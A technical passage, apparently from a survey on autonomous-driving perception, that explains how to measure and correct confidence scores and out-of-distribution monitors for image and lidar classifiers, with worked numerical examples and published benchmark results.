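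The choice of target also affects which monitor looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors, and Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of errors, but it had no such advantage when they scored the monitors on novelty. Developers usually fit a monitor to all the training data as examples of safe inputs, including the few that the network gets wrong. The same argument supports leaving those out. Doing so raised the share of errors that Outside-the-Box caught from 75% to 77%, and 68% of its rejections were justified either way.

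*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds for monitors, uses the same error-based definition. But a test can only count errors in the conditions it includes, so Ferreira and colleagues want developers to test a monitor on every threat that the safety analysis identifies. The test set should therefore still include unknown objects, as one source of errors among several.

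### Counting accepted and rejected outputs

Suppose the illustrative network's 10,000 test crops fall into two groups. The first has 8,000 crops, with a mean confidence of 99.5% and an accuracy of 99%. The other 2,000 have a mean confidence of 98% and an accuracy of 94%. The first group contains 80 errors and the second 120, which makes the familiar total of 200. A threshold between the groups gives these counts:

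| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 7,920 | 1,880 |
| Wrong label | 80 | 120 |

Two numbers describe the result:

coverage = accepted outputs / all outputs = 8,000 / 10,000 = 80%

selective risk = accepted errors / accepted outputs = 80 / 8,000 = 1%

The threshold halves the error rate among the labels that the planner receives, from 2% to 1%. But the car now rejects two outputs a second, or 7,200 an hour, and 6,768 of these are false alarms. That is 188 times the 36 alarms that seemed too many earlier. The planner still receives 288 wrong labels an hour.

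Selective risk can weight some errors more heavily than others. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines it with a general loss instead of an error count, partly because accuracy is often misleading when some classes are much rarer than others. A developer could assign a loss of 100 to a pedestrian labelled "background" and 1 to a car labelled "cyclist". The selective risk would then be the total loss on accepted outputs divided by the number of accepted outputs.

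Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics*, use two measures, both calculated as shares of all outputs. The remaining error rate is the share that the system accepts although they are wrong, here 0.8%, and it tracks danger. The remaining accuracy rate is the share that are accepted and correct, here 79.2%, and it tracks how much of the time the vehicle can work normally. The remaining error rate means little on its own, because rejecting half of all crops at random would halve it from 2% to 1% without making the accepted labels any more reliable.

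The researchers therefore plotted one rate against the other for every threshold. On CIFAR-10, they could cut the remaining error rate from almost 12% to 2% by letting the remaining accuracy rate fall to 75%. The system would then reject 23% of images, and 2.6% of those it accepted would still be wrong. On photographs of German traffic signs, which are easier to classify, the first reductions in the error rate lowered accuracy much less. The softmax score did surprisingly well there, but its curve stopped at a higher error rate than the other methods could reach. For a vehicle with a strict error limit, the lowest error rate a score can reach may matter more than its performance at moderate thresholds.

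### Checking the percentages

The expected calibration error (ECE) shows how far the stated confidence is from the observed accuracy. The developer sorts outputs into bins by score, and then calculates

ECE = sum over bins of (share of outputs in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − mean confidence in the bin|

With the two groups as bins, the illustrative network has an ECE of 0.8 × 0.005 + 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points. Although this ECE is small, the scores in the second group imply that 2% of labels are wrong when 6% are. A planner that multiplies the chance of an error by its consequences would underestimate the risk in that group by a factor of three.

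The ECE also depends on how the scores are binned. Suppose the scores had averaged 98.1% in the first group and 97.6% in the second, with the accuracies still 99% and 94%. The network would be underconfident on the first group and overconfident on the second. Separate bins would give an ECE of 0.0144, but in a single bin the two gaps would cancel and the ECE would be zero. With ten bins of equal width, a common choice, the top bin runs from 90% to 100% and would hold nearly all the outputs of an accurate network.

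Very narrow bins have the opposite problem. Each holds only a few outputs, so its accuracy varies by chance, and the formula counts that variation as miscalibration. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, calculate the effect for a squared version of ECE, which averages the squared gaps. For perfectly calibrated scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, the estimate averages about K/(6n) for K bins and n examples. With 50 bins and 1,000 examples, that is 0.0083, as large as the true value for a network whose scores are all 9 percentage points too high.

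No method removes this difficulty completely. If scores hardly ever repeat exactly, a test yields one outcome for each score, and the accuracy at neighbouring scores could in principle be quite different. Chatterjee and Barber cite a proof that, without some assumption about this, no estimate of ECE is reliable for every possible set of data, however large the sample. Their alternative, rankECE, dispenses with bins. It puts the outputs in order of score and compares each with the next:

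rankECE = (1/n) × [ (y₁ − s₁)(y₂ − s₂) + (y₂ − s₂)(y₃ − s₃) + … ]

Here s is the score, and y is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose two neighbouring crops from the second group each have a score of 98% and a 94% chance of being right. The difference y − s then averages −0.04 for each crop. If the two outcomes are independent, the product of the two differences averages 0.0016, which is the square of the gap between the score and the chance of being right. The square of a single difference would average much more, because it would also include the random variation in the outcome. Over both groups, the product averages about 0.00034.

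The average value of rankECE never exceeds the true squared error, and it is much lower only when the gap between confidence and accuracy changes sharply from one score to the next. In simulations, Chatterjee and Barber found that rankECE was closer to the true value than binned estimates were. They also tried it on language models that judged whether product reviews were positive. For that test, the "true" value was a corrected binned estimate from a larger sample, so the test is less independent than it looks.

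They didn't test it on images. In driving data, successive crops of one object have similar scores, so they can end up next to each other in the ranking, and their outcomes are not independent. Two wrong labels for the same cyclist would then look like evidence of miscalibration, so a developer would first have to pick crops from separate scenes. The sample also needs to be large. With 10,000 crops, their general guarantee is only that the estimate will lie within about 0.03 of its average 95% of the time. That margin is about 90 times the 0.00034 in the example. Their test for perfect calibration is more sensitive because it uses the scatter expected if the scores were exactly right, which is about 0.0001 here.

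The Brier score avoids bins altogether by comparing the probabilities with what actually happened. For each crop it adds up the squared differences over all classes:

Brier score = average over crops of the sum over classes of (share given to the class − truth)²

The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probability the network gives each class and the truth, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the network gives 84% to pedestrian, 11% to cyclist, and 3% and 2% to the other two classes, it scores 0.039 when the crop shows a pedestrian and 1.50 when it shows a cyclist. Lower is better, and a network gets the best average score by outputting the true probabilities, not by exaggerating them. A simpler version, in the table below, compares only the softmax score with whether the label was right.

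A single Brier score mixes accuracy, calibration and the ability to separate correct outputs from incorrect ones. The illustrative network scores 0.0195 on the simpler version. It would score 0.0196 if it gave every crop a confidence of 98%, which would be useless for finding errors. The Brier score needs probabilities, so it can't assess a measure such as distance from the training data unless someone first converts that distance to a probability.

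### Checking the order

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, ignores the percentages and looks only at the order:

AUROC = chance that a random correct output scores higher than a random wrong one, counting ties as half

AUROC here is the pairwise comparison from the previous section, applied to correct and wrong outputs instead of familiar and unfamiliar ones, and random guessing still gives 0.5. It helps compare scores before anyone has chosen a threshold. But it doesn't depend on how common errors are, so it cannot show how many false alarms a driver would get.

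The false positive rate at 95% acceptance (FPR95) does fix a threshold:

FPR95 = share of wrong outputs still accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of correct ones

In research on novelty, FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. The 78% of house numbers accepted in Hein and colleagues' experiment is an example. The 95% is a convention, and it is too low for a moving vehicle. Rejecting 5% of the 35,280 correct labels in an hour would produce 1,764 false alarms, about one every two seconds. A car developer would do better to set the acceptance rate from the requirement, at 99.9% or higher, and report how many errors are still accepted.

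A confidence score can look better than it is when errors are rare. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) reports several measures for the softmax score of a small network that reads handwritten digits. The score's AUROC was 97.1% and its FPR95 was 14.9%. Another measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how many of the selected outputs are of the intended kind as a threshold selects more of them. This area was 99.94% when the aim was to select correct outputs, but only 37.7% when the aim was to select errors. Nearly all the network's outputs were correct, so even a random selection would be almost all correct, while the few errors were hard to separate from the many correct outputs with similar scores.

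A risk-coverage curve keeps the choice of threshold open. It plots selective risk against coverage for every threshold, so a developer can read off the error rate at any coverage the vehicle can afford. Two summaries reduce the curve to one number:

AURC = average selective risk over all coverages from 0 to 1

AUGRC = average of (accepted errors / all outputs) over the same coverages

AUGRC averages Henne and colleagues' remaining error rate. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) proposes AUGRC because AURC gives too much weight to errors with very high scores. If the highest-scoring of 10,000 crops is misclassified, selective risk is 100% when the system accepts only that crop, 50% when it accepts two, and so on. That error adds about 14 times as much to AURC as one in the middle of the ranking, but only twice as much to AUGRC. A high-confidence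 error is worse than a low-confidence one, but most of the extra weight in AURC comes from coverages too low for any vehicle to use.

AUGRC also has an exact relation to AUROC, where a is the network's accuracy:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + ½ (1 − a)²

The table shows all six measures for the illustrative network and for two variants with the same labels. In the first variant, each crop's score is the correct accuracy for its group, and in the second, every crop's score is 98%. For simplicity, every crop has its group's mean score, and ties are ordered at random.

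| Measure | Original scores (99.5% and 98%) | Corrected scores (99% and 94%) | 98% for every crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.012 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score (simpler version) | 0.0195 | 0.0192 | 0.0196 |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| FPR95 | 84% | 84% | 95% |
| AURC | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.020 |
| AUGRC | 0.0060 | 0.0060 | 0.0100 |

The constant score is useless, yet its ECE is as good as that of the corrected score. The four measures of order are identical for the original and corrected scores, although a planner could get the real chance of an error only from the corrected ones. A developer therefore needs at least one measure of each kind if the score will be used both to trigger rejections and to calculate risk.

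Even AURC and AUGRC average over many thresholds that the vehicle can't use. If false alarms are limited to 0.1% of decisions and the error rate is 2%, the vehicle can reject at most 2.1% of its outputs, so its coverage can't fall below 97.9%. For acceptance, the part of the curve above that coverage is more informative for the developer than the area under the whole curve.

### How the choice of metric reverses a ranking

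A method for producing a confidence score can also change the labels, which makes comparisons treacherous. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, give a clear example. Corbière and colleagues had designed ConfidNet, a second network that learns to predict how much probability the classifier gives to the true class. They reported that it beat the alternatives they tested, including Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the classifier many times with random units switched off and combines the results. Jaeger and colleagues compared the two methods again on CIFAR-100:

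| CIFAR-100, familiar test images | ConfidNet | Softmax averaged over Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (higher is better) | 73.3% | 75.5% |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 88.9% | 87.5% |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.0727 | 0.0670 |

ConfidNet was better at separating its classifier's errors from its correct labels, as the original study had found. However, averaging over dropout also made the labels themselves more accurate, with about 200 fewer errors on the 9,000 test images. AUROC does not reflect this improvement, because it is calculated only on the errors each method still makes. It can even rise when a method makes the classifier worse, as long as the additional errors are easy to spot. AURC reflects both effects, and dropout ranks first on it. Putting the published averages into the AUGRC formula gives the same order, with about 0.057 for ConfidNet and 0.053 for dropout.

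For a vehicle, AURC and AUGRC are more relevant, since an error that the network never makes can't reach the planner. The reversal occurs only because the accuracies differ. The formula shows that AUROC and AUGRC always rank two scores in the same order if both come from the same unchanged network.

Jaeger and colleagues then used AURC to compare a dozen scores on six image collections. The tests included damaged images, new varieties of known classes, and objects from unknown classes. None of the methods designed to improve on softmax beat it consistently. Scores from novelty-detection research did best on images very unlike the training data, such as house numbers shown to a network that classifies animals and vehicles. On damaged images, the softmax scores were usually better. The ranking may not carry over to cars, because none of the six collections shows traffic scenes. Still, the results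 are a good reason for developers to include plain softmax in every comparison.

The same study found that the softmax score had often looked worse than it was because of rounding. When one logit is far above the rest, the score is so close to 1 that a computer stores it as exactly 1, which creates ties among the most confident outputs. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 94.9% with 64-bit numbers, 85.9% with the usual 32 bits, and 69.3% when the researchers stored the logits with 16 bits. This rounding barely affects the labels, so a developer who checks only accuracy wouldn't notice it. The score could lose much of its value in the same way in a vehicle that runs its network at low precision to save time. Calculating the score with more digits, or shrinking the logits before softmax, largely prevents the ties.

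### Boxes and pixels

An object detector has no fixed list of outputs, so the developer first has to match its boxes to real objects, usually by requiring a minimum overlap. The developer can then compare the boxes' scores with the detector's precision, which is the share of boxes that match an object. Of the boxes with a score of 0.8, 80% should match an object. This calculation leaves out missed objects, such as a pedestrian without a box, because they have no score, so the developer has to count them separately.

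Low-score boxes can also hide a large gap between score and precision. Suppose 1,000 boxes have a score of 0.8 but a precision of 0.7, a gap of ten percentage points. Adding 9,000 boxes with a score and a precision of 0.02 cuts the average gap to one point, although the gap for the first 1,000 is still ten points. The average gaps of two detectors are therefore comparable only if their developers treat low-score boxes in the same way.

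Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, argue that flawed evaluations had led researchers to wrong conclusions about which calibration methods work. They propose assessing calibration and accuracy together and refine a version of ECE that accounts for the box's position. Under this measure, a score should equal precision multiplied by the average overlap between matched boxes and the real objects. If 80% of boxes match and their average overlap is 0.75, the score should be 0.6. This suits a planner that needs accurate object positions, but the score no longer distinguishes a doubtful object from a loosely fitting box.

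Segmentation networks, which label every pixel, can be assessed with the same statistics as classifiers, but large surfaces dominate averages over pixels. In an image of 2 million pixels, a distant pedestrian might cover 400. Even if the network labelled all 400 "road" with full confidence, the image's ECE could rise by no more than 0.0002. The BRAVO challenge, a 2024 competition for networks that segment street scenes, separately assessed accuracy and calibration on disturbed images and the detection of objects from classes absent in training. Separate results make it harder for good calibration on roads and buildings to compensate for a failure to detect an unknown obstacle, but a count of missed people is still needed.

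### How measurements go wrong

A large test set can still contain very few of the errors that matter. Suppose the car accepts 240 pedestrian crops in the illustrative test, and 12 of them have the wrong label. The selective risk for pedestrians is then 5%, five times the overall figure of 1%, but the 12 errors barely affect an average over 8,000 accepted crops. A separate figure for each important class would reveal the difference, but it would be very uncertain, because 12 errors in 240 are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 9%.

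Even that range is valid only if the 240 crops are independent. If the 12 errors came from one pedestrian who looked like a cyclist and was filmed for just over a second, the test would contain a single mistake repeated 12 times. Henne and colleagues warn of a related problem on handwritten digits. The best methods there differed by only a few wrong predictions, which could be due to chance in how each network was trained.

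Reusing the same test data makes results look better than they are. If five scores each have a true selective risk of 1.1%, all of them should fail a limit of 1%, but each has about a 20% chance of passing a test on 8,000 accepted crops by luck. If their results were independent, at least one would pass about 70% of the time, and a developer who reported only that one would appear to have met the requirement. Trying many thresholds on one score has a similar effect. Developers can avoid this by choosing the score and the threshold on one set of data, then measuring them once on another. Guérin and colleagues set this question aside and gave most of the monitors the best possible threshold for each test. That is reasonable for a comparison, but it shows better results than a vehicle could achieve, since nobody knows the right labels in advance.

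A properly chosen threshold can still fail when conditions change. Jaeger and colleagues chose a threshold for ConfidNet on CIFAR-100 that should have kept selective risk below 15%. The risk stayed below that limit on new images of the same kind, but exceeded it on corrupted images, and by more as the corruption got worse. A developer therefore needs separate results for each condition in the operational design domain, such as rain or darkness, because an average would mostly reflect the most common conditions.

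## Correcting the score with recalibration, ensembles and learned confidence

A developer can correct a score that fails these tests without starting again with a new classifier. The easiest method rescales the numbers the network already produces. Other methods average several networks, change the form of the output, or train a second network to predict when the classifier is wrong. All of these methods learn from labelled examples, so a correction learned on clear days may be wrong in fog.

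### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number, the temperature T, before softmax:

share of class k = exp(logit k / T) / (exp(logit 1 / T) + exp(logit 2 / T) + … )

A temperature T of 2 halves the logits, which lowers the score in the earlier example from 97.3% to 78.9%. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the largest share approaches 100% as T approaches zero, and the shares become equal as T grows very large, at 25% each for four classes.

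Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number, so the largest logit stays the largest. For a single network, the answer therefore doesn't change, and the error rate the developer has already measured still applies.

The developer chooses the temperature T using labelled crops kept out of training. The network runs once on these crops, and the developer stores the logits. A simple search then finds the T with the lowest average cross-entropy loss, with the network's weights fixed, as Corbière (2022) describes in the doctoral thesis *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving*. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* instead picks the T with the lowest ECE. The loss seems the safer choice because ECE depends on how the developer bins the scores.

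The simplified network from earlier, whose numbers are invented, illustrates the search. Its inflated logits are 12, 4, 2 and 0 in some order, and it gets 2% of crops wrong.

| Temperature | Softmax score | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no correction) | 99.96% | 0.160 |
| 1.84 (lowest loss) | 98.2% | 0.106 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 0.107 |
| 4 | 78.9% | 0.277 |

The best temperature brings the score close to the true accuracy of 98%. A temperature of 4 lowers the score far too much, so a planner using that score would predict 21 errors in 100 crops when only 2 occur.

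In the car, the correction requires four divisions per crop. It also needs fairly little data, since there is only one number to fit. The 200 errors in 10,000 independent crops would be enough to estimate the overall error rate to within about 0.3 percentage points.

### What one number cannot correct

Temperature scaling can change the ranking of inputs when there are more than two classes, although Corbière's thesis states that it leaves the ranking unchanged. Suppose one crop has the logits 4.5, 0, 0 and 0, and another has 8, 5, 0 and 0. Their scores are 96.8% and 95.2%, but at a temperature of 2 they become 76.0% and 79.4%, so the order reverses. The thesis's conclusion that temperature scaling is a poor way to find errors still holds, because a single number shared by all crops contains no information about which ones are misclassified.

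A single temperature also can't correct underconfidence and overconfidence at the same time. In the earlier example where two gaps cancelled out, the network was underconfident on 8,000 crops and overconfident on the other 2,000. A higher temperature would improve the scores of the 2,000 but worsen those of the 8,000.

*Optical aberrations in autonomous driving* (2024) lists several more flexible versions of temperature scaling. One of them, ensemble temperature scaling, takes a weighted average of the rescaled class probabilities, the original probabilities and an even split across the classes. If the even split has a weight of 10%, no score in a four-class network can exceed 92.5%.

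Other versions choose a temperature for each input. *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (2022) trains a separate module to do this from the classifier's internal values. When the researchers gradually changed these values from those typical of one class to those of another, the temperature rose in between for some pairs of classes and stayed high between cats and dogs. The method also improved calibration on damaged CIFAR-10 images for various networks. For driving, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CCTR*, used a network that sets the temperature of each predicted path from its context and history, and reported calibration 11% to 22% better than existing methods. However, the temperature now comes from another learned model, which can be wrong on unfamiliar inputs.

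A small improvement from temperature scaling can be a sign that a single temperature isn't enough to correct the network's confidence. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti, 2026) cites a study by Özkan and colleagues (2026) of a network that predicts vehicle motion, in which temperature scaling reduced ECE only from 0.043 to 0.038, about 12%, without affecting accuracy. Most of the remaining error probably had little to do with the overall size of the logits, although chance variation within the bins may account for some of it.

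Kılınç and colleagues predicted lane changes from drone recordings of highway traffic, using two statistical models that are not neural networks. The most effective correction they tested was isotonic regression, which replaces each score with the success rate observed at similar scores. Where a group of higher scores has a lower success rate than the group below it, the method merges the two, so the corrected scores rise in steps. This cut the calibration error from 0.093 to 0.036 for one model and from 0.056 to 0.022 for the other. Beta calibration, which fits a smooth curve with three parameters, reduced the errors to 0.054 and 0.031. The study did not test temperature scaling.

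Isotonic regression can correct more complicated errors than a single temperature can, but it needs more data to do so reliably. The lane-change tests used only about 480 examples at a time and averaged the results over three samples, so small differences between methods could be due to chance. The researchers also corrected each class separately and then rescaled the results to add up to one. This can change the predicted class, and accuracy fell by about half a point for one model and rose by a similar amount for the other.

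The correction also depends on the mix of test examples. Kılınç and colleagues used equal numbers of left changes, right changes and vehicles staying in lane, so two-thirds of the examples were lane changes. On a real highway, vehicles stay in lane most of the time, so a correction fitted to the balanced mix would greatly overstate the chance of a lane change, even on the same road in the same weather.

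### Averaging several networks

A deep ensemble is a group of networks trained separately for the same task, starting from different random weights. The car runs all of them on each crop and averages their shares. Suppose five versions of the illustrative network classify the person on the recumbent bicycle. Three of them give 97% to "pedestrian" and 2% to "cyclist", while the other two give 4% and 95%. The averages are 60% and 39%, although each network alone gives at least 95% to one class.

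The largest averaged share cannot exceed the average of the networks' own softmax scores, so averaging lowers confidence or leaves it unchanged. This helps if the networks are overconfident. If each network is well calibrated, the ensemble is likely to be underconfident, because averaging often makes the labels more accurate while lowering the scores. The developer can correct this by fitting a temperature after averaging, using the logarithms of the averaged shares as logits.

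An ensemble of five networks needs five times the training, memory and computing of a single network. The example car would have to make 50 network runs a second instead of 10 for every object it classifies. That may be practical for small crops but not for a large network that processes the whole image.

Monte Carlo dropout avoids the extra training and memory, because it averages repeated runs of a single network. Many networks already use dropout in training, so that they don't depend too heavily on any one unit, and the developer only has to leave it switched on. The repeated runs still take time. Turacan, Reichert and colleagues (2026), in *Invascal*, measured the cost on a network that labels every point of a lidar scan. Their recordings came from rural Australian roads in rainy conditions:

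| | ECE, all classes | ECE, "person" | Scans per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 4.8% | 62.9% | 70.8 |
| Temperature scaling | 3.7% | 57.5% | 71.3 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 50 runs | 3.9% | 54.5% | 3.6 |

Dropout made the network about 20 times slower and improved overall calibration slightly less than temperature scaling did. On a powerful desktop graphics card, it processed 3.6 scans a second, too slow for a car that makes ten decisions a second. Fewer runs would be faster, but the averages would be noisier.

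The "person" column is more worrying because both corrections left a gap of more than 50 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. The overall figure barely reflects this gap because people account for so few lidar points. The network also recognised people poorly in these recordings.

### Evidential outputs

An evidential network tries to get a similar warning from a single run. Instead of one set of shares, it outputs an amount of evidence for each class, which can be zero or any positive number. These amounts define a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how likely each possible set of class shares is. In the usual version,

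concentration of class k = 1 + evidence for class k

share of class k = concentration of class k / sum of all concentrations

vacuity = number of classes / sum of all concentrations

With no evidence, every class of the illustrative network gets a concentration of 1 and a share of 25%, and the vacuity is 1. If the network finds 96 units of evidence for "pedestrian" and none for anything else, the share for "pedestrian" is 97% and the vacuity is 0.04. If it finds 48 units each for "pedestrian" and "cyclist", each gets a share of 49%, but the vacuity is still 0.04.

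Ideally, the ambiguous crop taken at dusk would produce plenty of evidence for two classes, while an unfamiliar object would produce little for any. Vacuity is the same for the clear pedestrian and the ambiguous crop, so Turacan and colleagues also calculate entropy, which measures how evenly the shares are spread.

Ordinary labels don't include how much evidence the network should report, so developers train it with a loss that rewards evidence for the correct class. They often add a penalty that pushes evidence for the other classes towards zero. Turacan and colleagues compared three earlier losses of this kind with their own method, Invascal. The table shows results for one network on SemanticKITTI, a collection of suburban lidar scans. The last three columns give the overlap between predicted and true regions, where 100% is perfect.

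| Training | ECE | Overlap, average over classes | Overlap, person | Overlap, bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 6.0% | 59.7% | 63.7% | 32.2% |
| Evidential, log loss with penalty | 3.3% | 50.6% | 36.0% | 2.1% |
| Evidential, expected cross-entropy | 3.7% | 47.3% | 39.9% | 0.0% |
| Evidential, squared error with penalty | 2.5% | 46.5% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Invascal | 4.6% | 59.0% | 63.5% | 41.1% |

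The squared-error loss gave the best calibration by this measure but almost stopped the network from recognising people. The effect on accuracy depends on the network. With a different one on the same scans, the log loss raised the average overlap from 52.9% to 55.5% and nearly halved the ECE. The squared-error loss again led to poor recognition of people, with an overlap of 7.7%. Evidential training changes the classifier itself, so the developer has to repeat the accuracy tests for every important class.

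Invascal avoids most of this damage by separating the choice of class from the amount of evidence. One part of the network produces ordinary softmax shares, and another produces a single number, the strength s:

share of class k = (1 + s × softmax share of class k) / (number of classes + s)

For a crop with a softmax score of 97.3%, a strength of 1 would give a final score of 39.5%, and a strength of 100 would give 94.5%. The order of the classes stays the same. In the test on rainy rural roads, this method reduced the overall ECE to 2.8% at 64.9 scans a second, but the ECE for people was still 54.2%. These results come from the method's own developers. They fitted the temperature for the comparison on a quarter of the validation data and tested every method on the rest, so the experiment doesn't show how the methods would compare on roads unlike those in the recordings.

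### A second network that predicts errors

Turacan and colleagues train the strength using the softmax share that the network gives to the correct class. Corbière and colleagues had designed ConfidNet to predict this same quantity, which is called the true class probability. When the predicted label is right, the true class probability equals the softmax score. Suppose a crop with the logits 6, 2, 1 and 0 shows a cyclist, the class with the second-highest logit. The softmax score is 97.3%, but the true class probability is only 1.8%.

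If the true class probability is above one half, the predicted label must be right, because no other class can have a larger share. The label must be wrong if the probability is below one divided by the number of classes. With four classes, only values between 25% and 50% leave any doubt. The correct class is unknown while the car is driving, so ConfidNet has to estimate this probability.

ConfidNet passes the output of the classifier's next-to-last layer through five more layers to produce a number between 0 and 1. Training reduces the squared difference between that number and the true class probability, while the classifier's weights stay fixed. The developers then copy the classifier's earlier layers and adjust the copy to predict confidence. The original classifier still produces the same labels, but the car has to run both sets of layers, which can nearly double the computation.

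ConfidNet brought only a small improvement on CamVid, a collection of road scenes with a label for every pixel. At a threshold that accepted 95% of correct pixels, plain softmax also accepted 63.9% of the wrong ones, Monte Carlo dropout 63.0% and ConfidNet 61.5%. The gains were much larger for a small network that reads handwritten digits, where the area under the precision-recall curve for errors rose from 37.7% to 57.4%. Jaeger and colleagues later found that no method in their comparison consistently beat softmax, which is another reason not to expect much from ConfidNet on a road.

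ConfidNet also has few errors to learn from, because a good classifier makes few mistakes on its training data. When Corbière and colleagues trained ConfidNet on a held-out tenth of the data instead, the digit result fell from 57.3% to 33.4%. The result barely changed on CamVid and rose slightly on CIFAR-100, where the classifier was right on 96% of its training images but only 66% of new ones. The illustrative network makes 200 errors in 10,000 held-out crops, which is plenty for fitting one temperature but very few for training a network.

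ConfidNet estimates the true class probability, which can differ from the chance that a label is right. Suppose it can't distinguish right from wrong labels among crops with the logits 6, 2, 1 and 0, and 98% of these crops are labelled correctly. Its best output is then their average true class probability, which is 95.4% rather than 98%. This score would therefore also need recalibration before a planner could use it as the probability that a label is right.

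### When a correction is enough

Temperature scaling is often enough when the vehicle works in known conditions, the held-out data represent those conditions, and the planner needs probabilities. A shuttle on a fixed route could meet all three requirements if its developer records the route in every season and light. The held-out crops should include the same proportions of pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles as the route does, and the developer should check separately that the correction works for pedestrians.

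If the main purpose is to reject wrong labels, rescaling does little, and the developer has to compare risk-coverage curves to see whether another method justifies its extra computation. An ensemble can also correct some of the labels. However, Corbière points out that ensembles and similar methods based on repeated runs still give poor confidence estimates in some cases. An ensemble is hard to justify if one larger network with temperature scaling would achieve the same result with the same amount of computation.

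### When the conditions change

Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, showed that these corrections can stop working when images differ from the training data. They trained classifiers on undamaged CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs, then tested them on copies with 16 kinds of damage, including blur, noise and artificial fog, at five levels of severity. They compared plain softmax, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles and other methods. Calibration got worse with every method as the damage increased. Temperature scaling worked well on undamaged and slightly damaged images but fell well behind the better methods on more heavily damaged ones. Deep ensembles did best on most measures, and about five networks were often enough.

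The ranking is useful history, but the networks predate the vision transformer and the damage was artificial. The 2026 studies of lidar and lane changes don't show whether the ranking holds for driving, because in each study the corrections were fitted and tested on data from the same source, and the lane changes were recorded only on sunny days.

A correction can also improve the score in new conditions without making it reliable there. *Re-Examining Calibration* (2022) fitted temperatures for systems that answer written questions, using one collection of questions, and tested them on three others. The calibration error fell on all three but remained higher than on the original collection. By another measure of calibration, temperature scaling did not significantly improve the score even on questions from the original collection.

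An invented test of the illustrative network shows what such a failure would look like on a road. On the home test set, the corrected score averages 98.2% and the accuracy is 98%. On 1,000 crops taken in fog, the score averages 97%, but the accuracy is only 90%. A planner using these scores would calculate 30 wrong labels when there are actually 100. If fog makes up 1% of all test crops, the seven-point gap adds only 0.07 points to the overall ECE. The score also drops too little in fog to warn the car.

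The developer therefore has to check for this failure before release, using labelled data from conditions that were not used to fit the correction. Yandex Research's *Vehicle Motion Prediction*, a benchmark for predicting where vehicles will go, allows such a test. Its familiar data contain no rain or snow, while its shifted data include such weather and come from other cities. Developers can adjust a method using shifted data from Skolkovo, Modiin and Tel Aviv, but the final evaluation uses shifted data from Innopolis and Ann Arbor.

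*Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* tests a method that predicts the temperature from the image and the logits, varying both the calibration data and the test data. A developer can run a simpler version of this check by fitting a separate temperature for each condition. If clear weather needs 1.8 and fog needs 3, no single temperature will suit both. The car could switch between the two values, but only if it can recognise fog reliably and the developer has enough labelled crops from foggy roads. With 50 errors in 500 independent crops, the true error rate in fog could still be anywhere from about 7% to 13%.

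## Using out-of-distribution scores

A correction fitted on clear days would be less risky if the car could detect when it was no longer in those conditions. Out-of-distribution (OOD) scores are meant to provide that warning. They should be high for inputs like the training data and low for everything else. Most of them work on an already trained network without changing its weights.

The developer calculates the score for ordinary crops kept out of training and chooses a threshold, λ, that accepts a set share of them. In the car, a runtime monitor applies one rule to each new crop x:

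flag the crop if score(x) < λ

To accept 95% of the 10,000 test crops in the running example, the developer sorts them by score and sets λ between the 500th and 501st lowest scores. The monitor will then flag about 5% of ordinary crops, as long as conditions stay the same. The share of novel crops it will detect is unknown, because nobody has a sample of everything a car might encounter.

Many scores also have settings to adjust, and adjusting them on the test images can unintentionally inflate the results. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for these scores, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out that several earlier studies chose the settings using the same unfamiliar images they later tested on. OpenOOD keeps a separate set of images for tuning, with different classes from those in the test.

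### Scores from the logits

The softmax score is the usual baseline. A method called ODIN modifies it in two ways. It divides the logits by a large temperature, and it shifts every pixel slightly before running the network again:

shifted image = x + ε × sign(gradient of the log softmax score)

ODIN uses the gradient, which gives the effect of each pixel value on the score, to shift every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the score. The method relies on the observation that this shift tends to raise the score more on familiar images than on unfamiliar ones. The extra steps at least double the computation for each crop.

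Softmax discards the overall level of the logits at any temperature, so ODIN's high temperature does not recover it. The energy score does keep the level. It uses the logarithm of the sum at the bottom of the softmax fraction:

log-sum-exp = ln(exp(logit 1) + exp(logit 2) + … )

The energy is this number with a minus sign, so familiar inputs should have low energy. The two sets of logits from the earlier discussion of softmax show the difference:

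| Score | Logits 6, 2, 1, 0 | Logits 2, −2, −3, −4 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| Softmax score at a temperature of 1,000 | 25.09% | 25.09% |
| Largest logit | 6 | 2 |
| Log-sum-exp | 6.03 | 2.03 |

A threshold of 4 on the log-sum-exp would accept the first crop and flag the second. That helps only if low logits indicate unfamiliar objects in this network, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee. *CORE* (2026) notes that all these scores miss any unfamiliar object that produces the same confident logits as a pedestrian.

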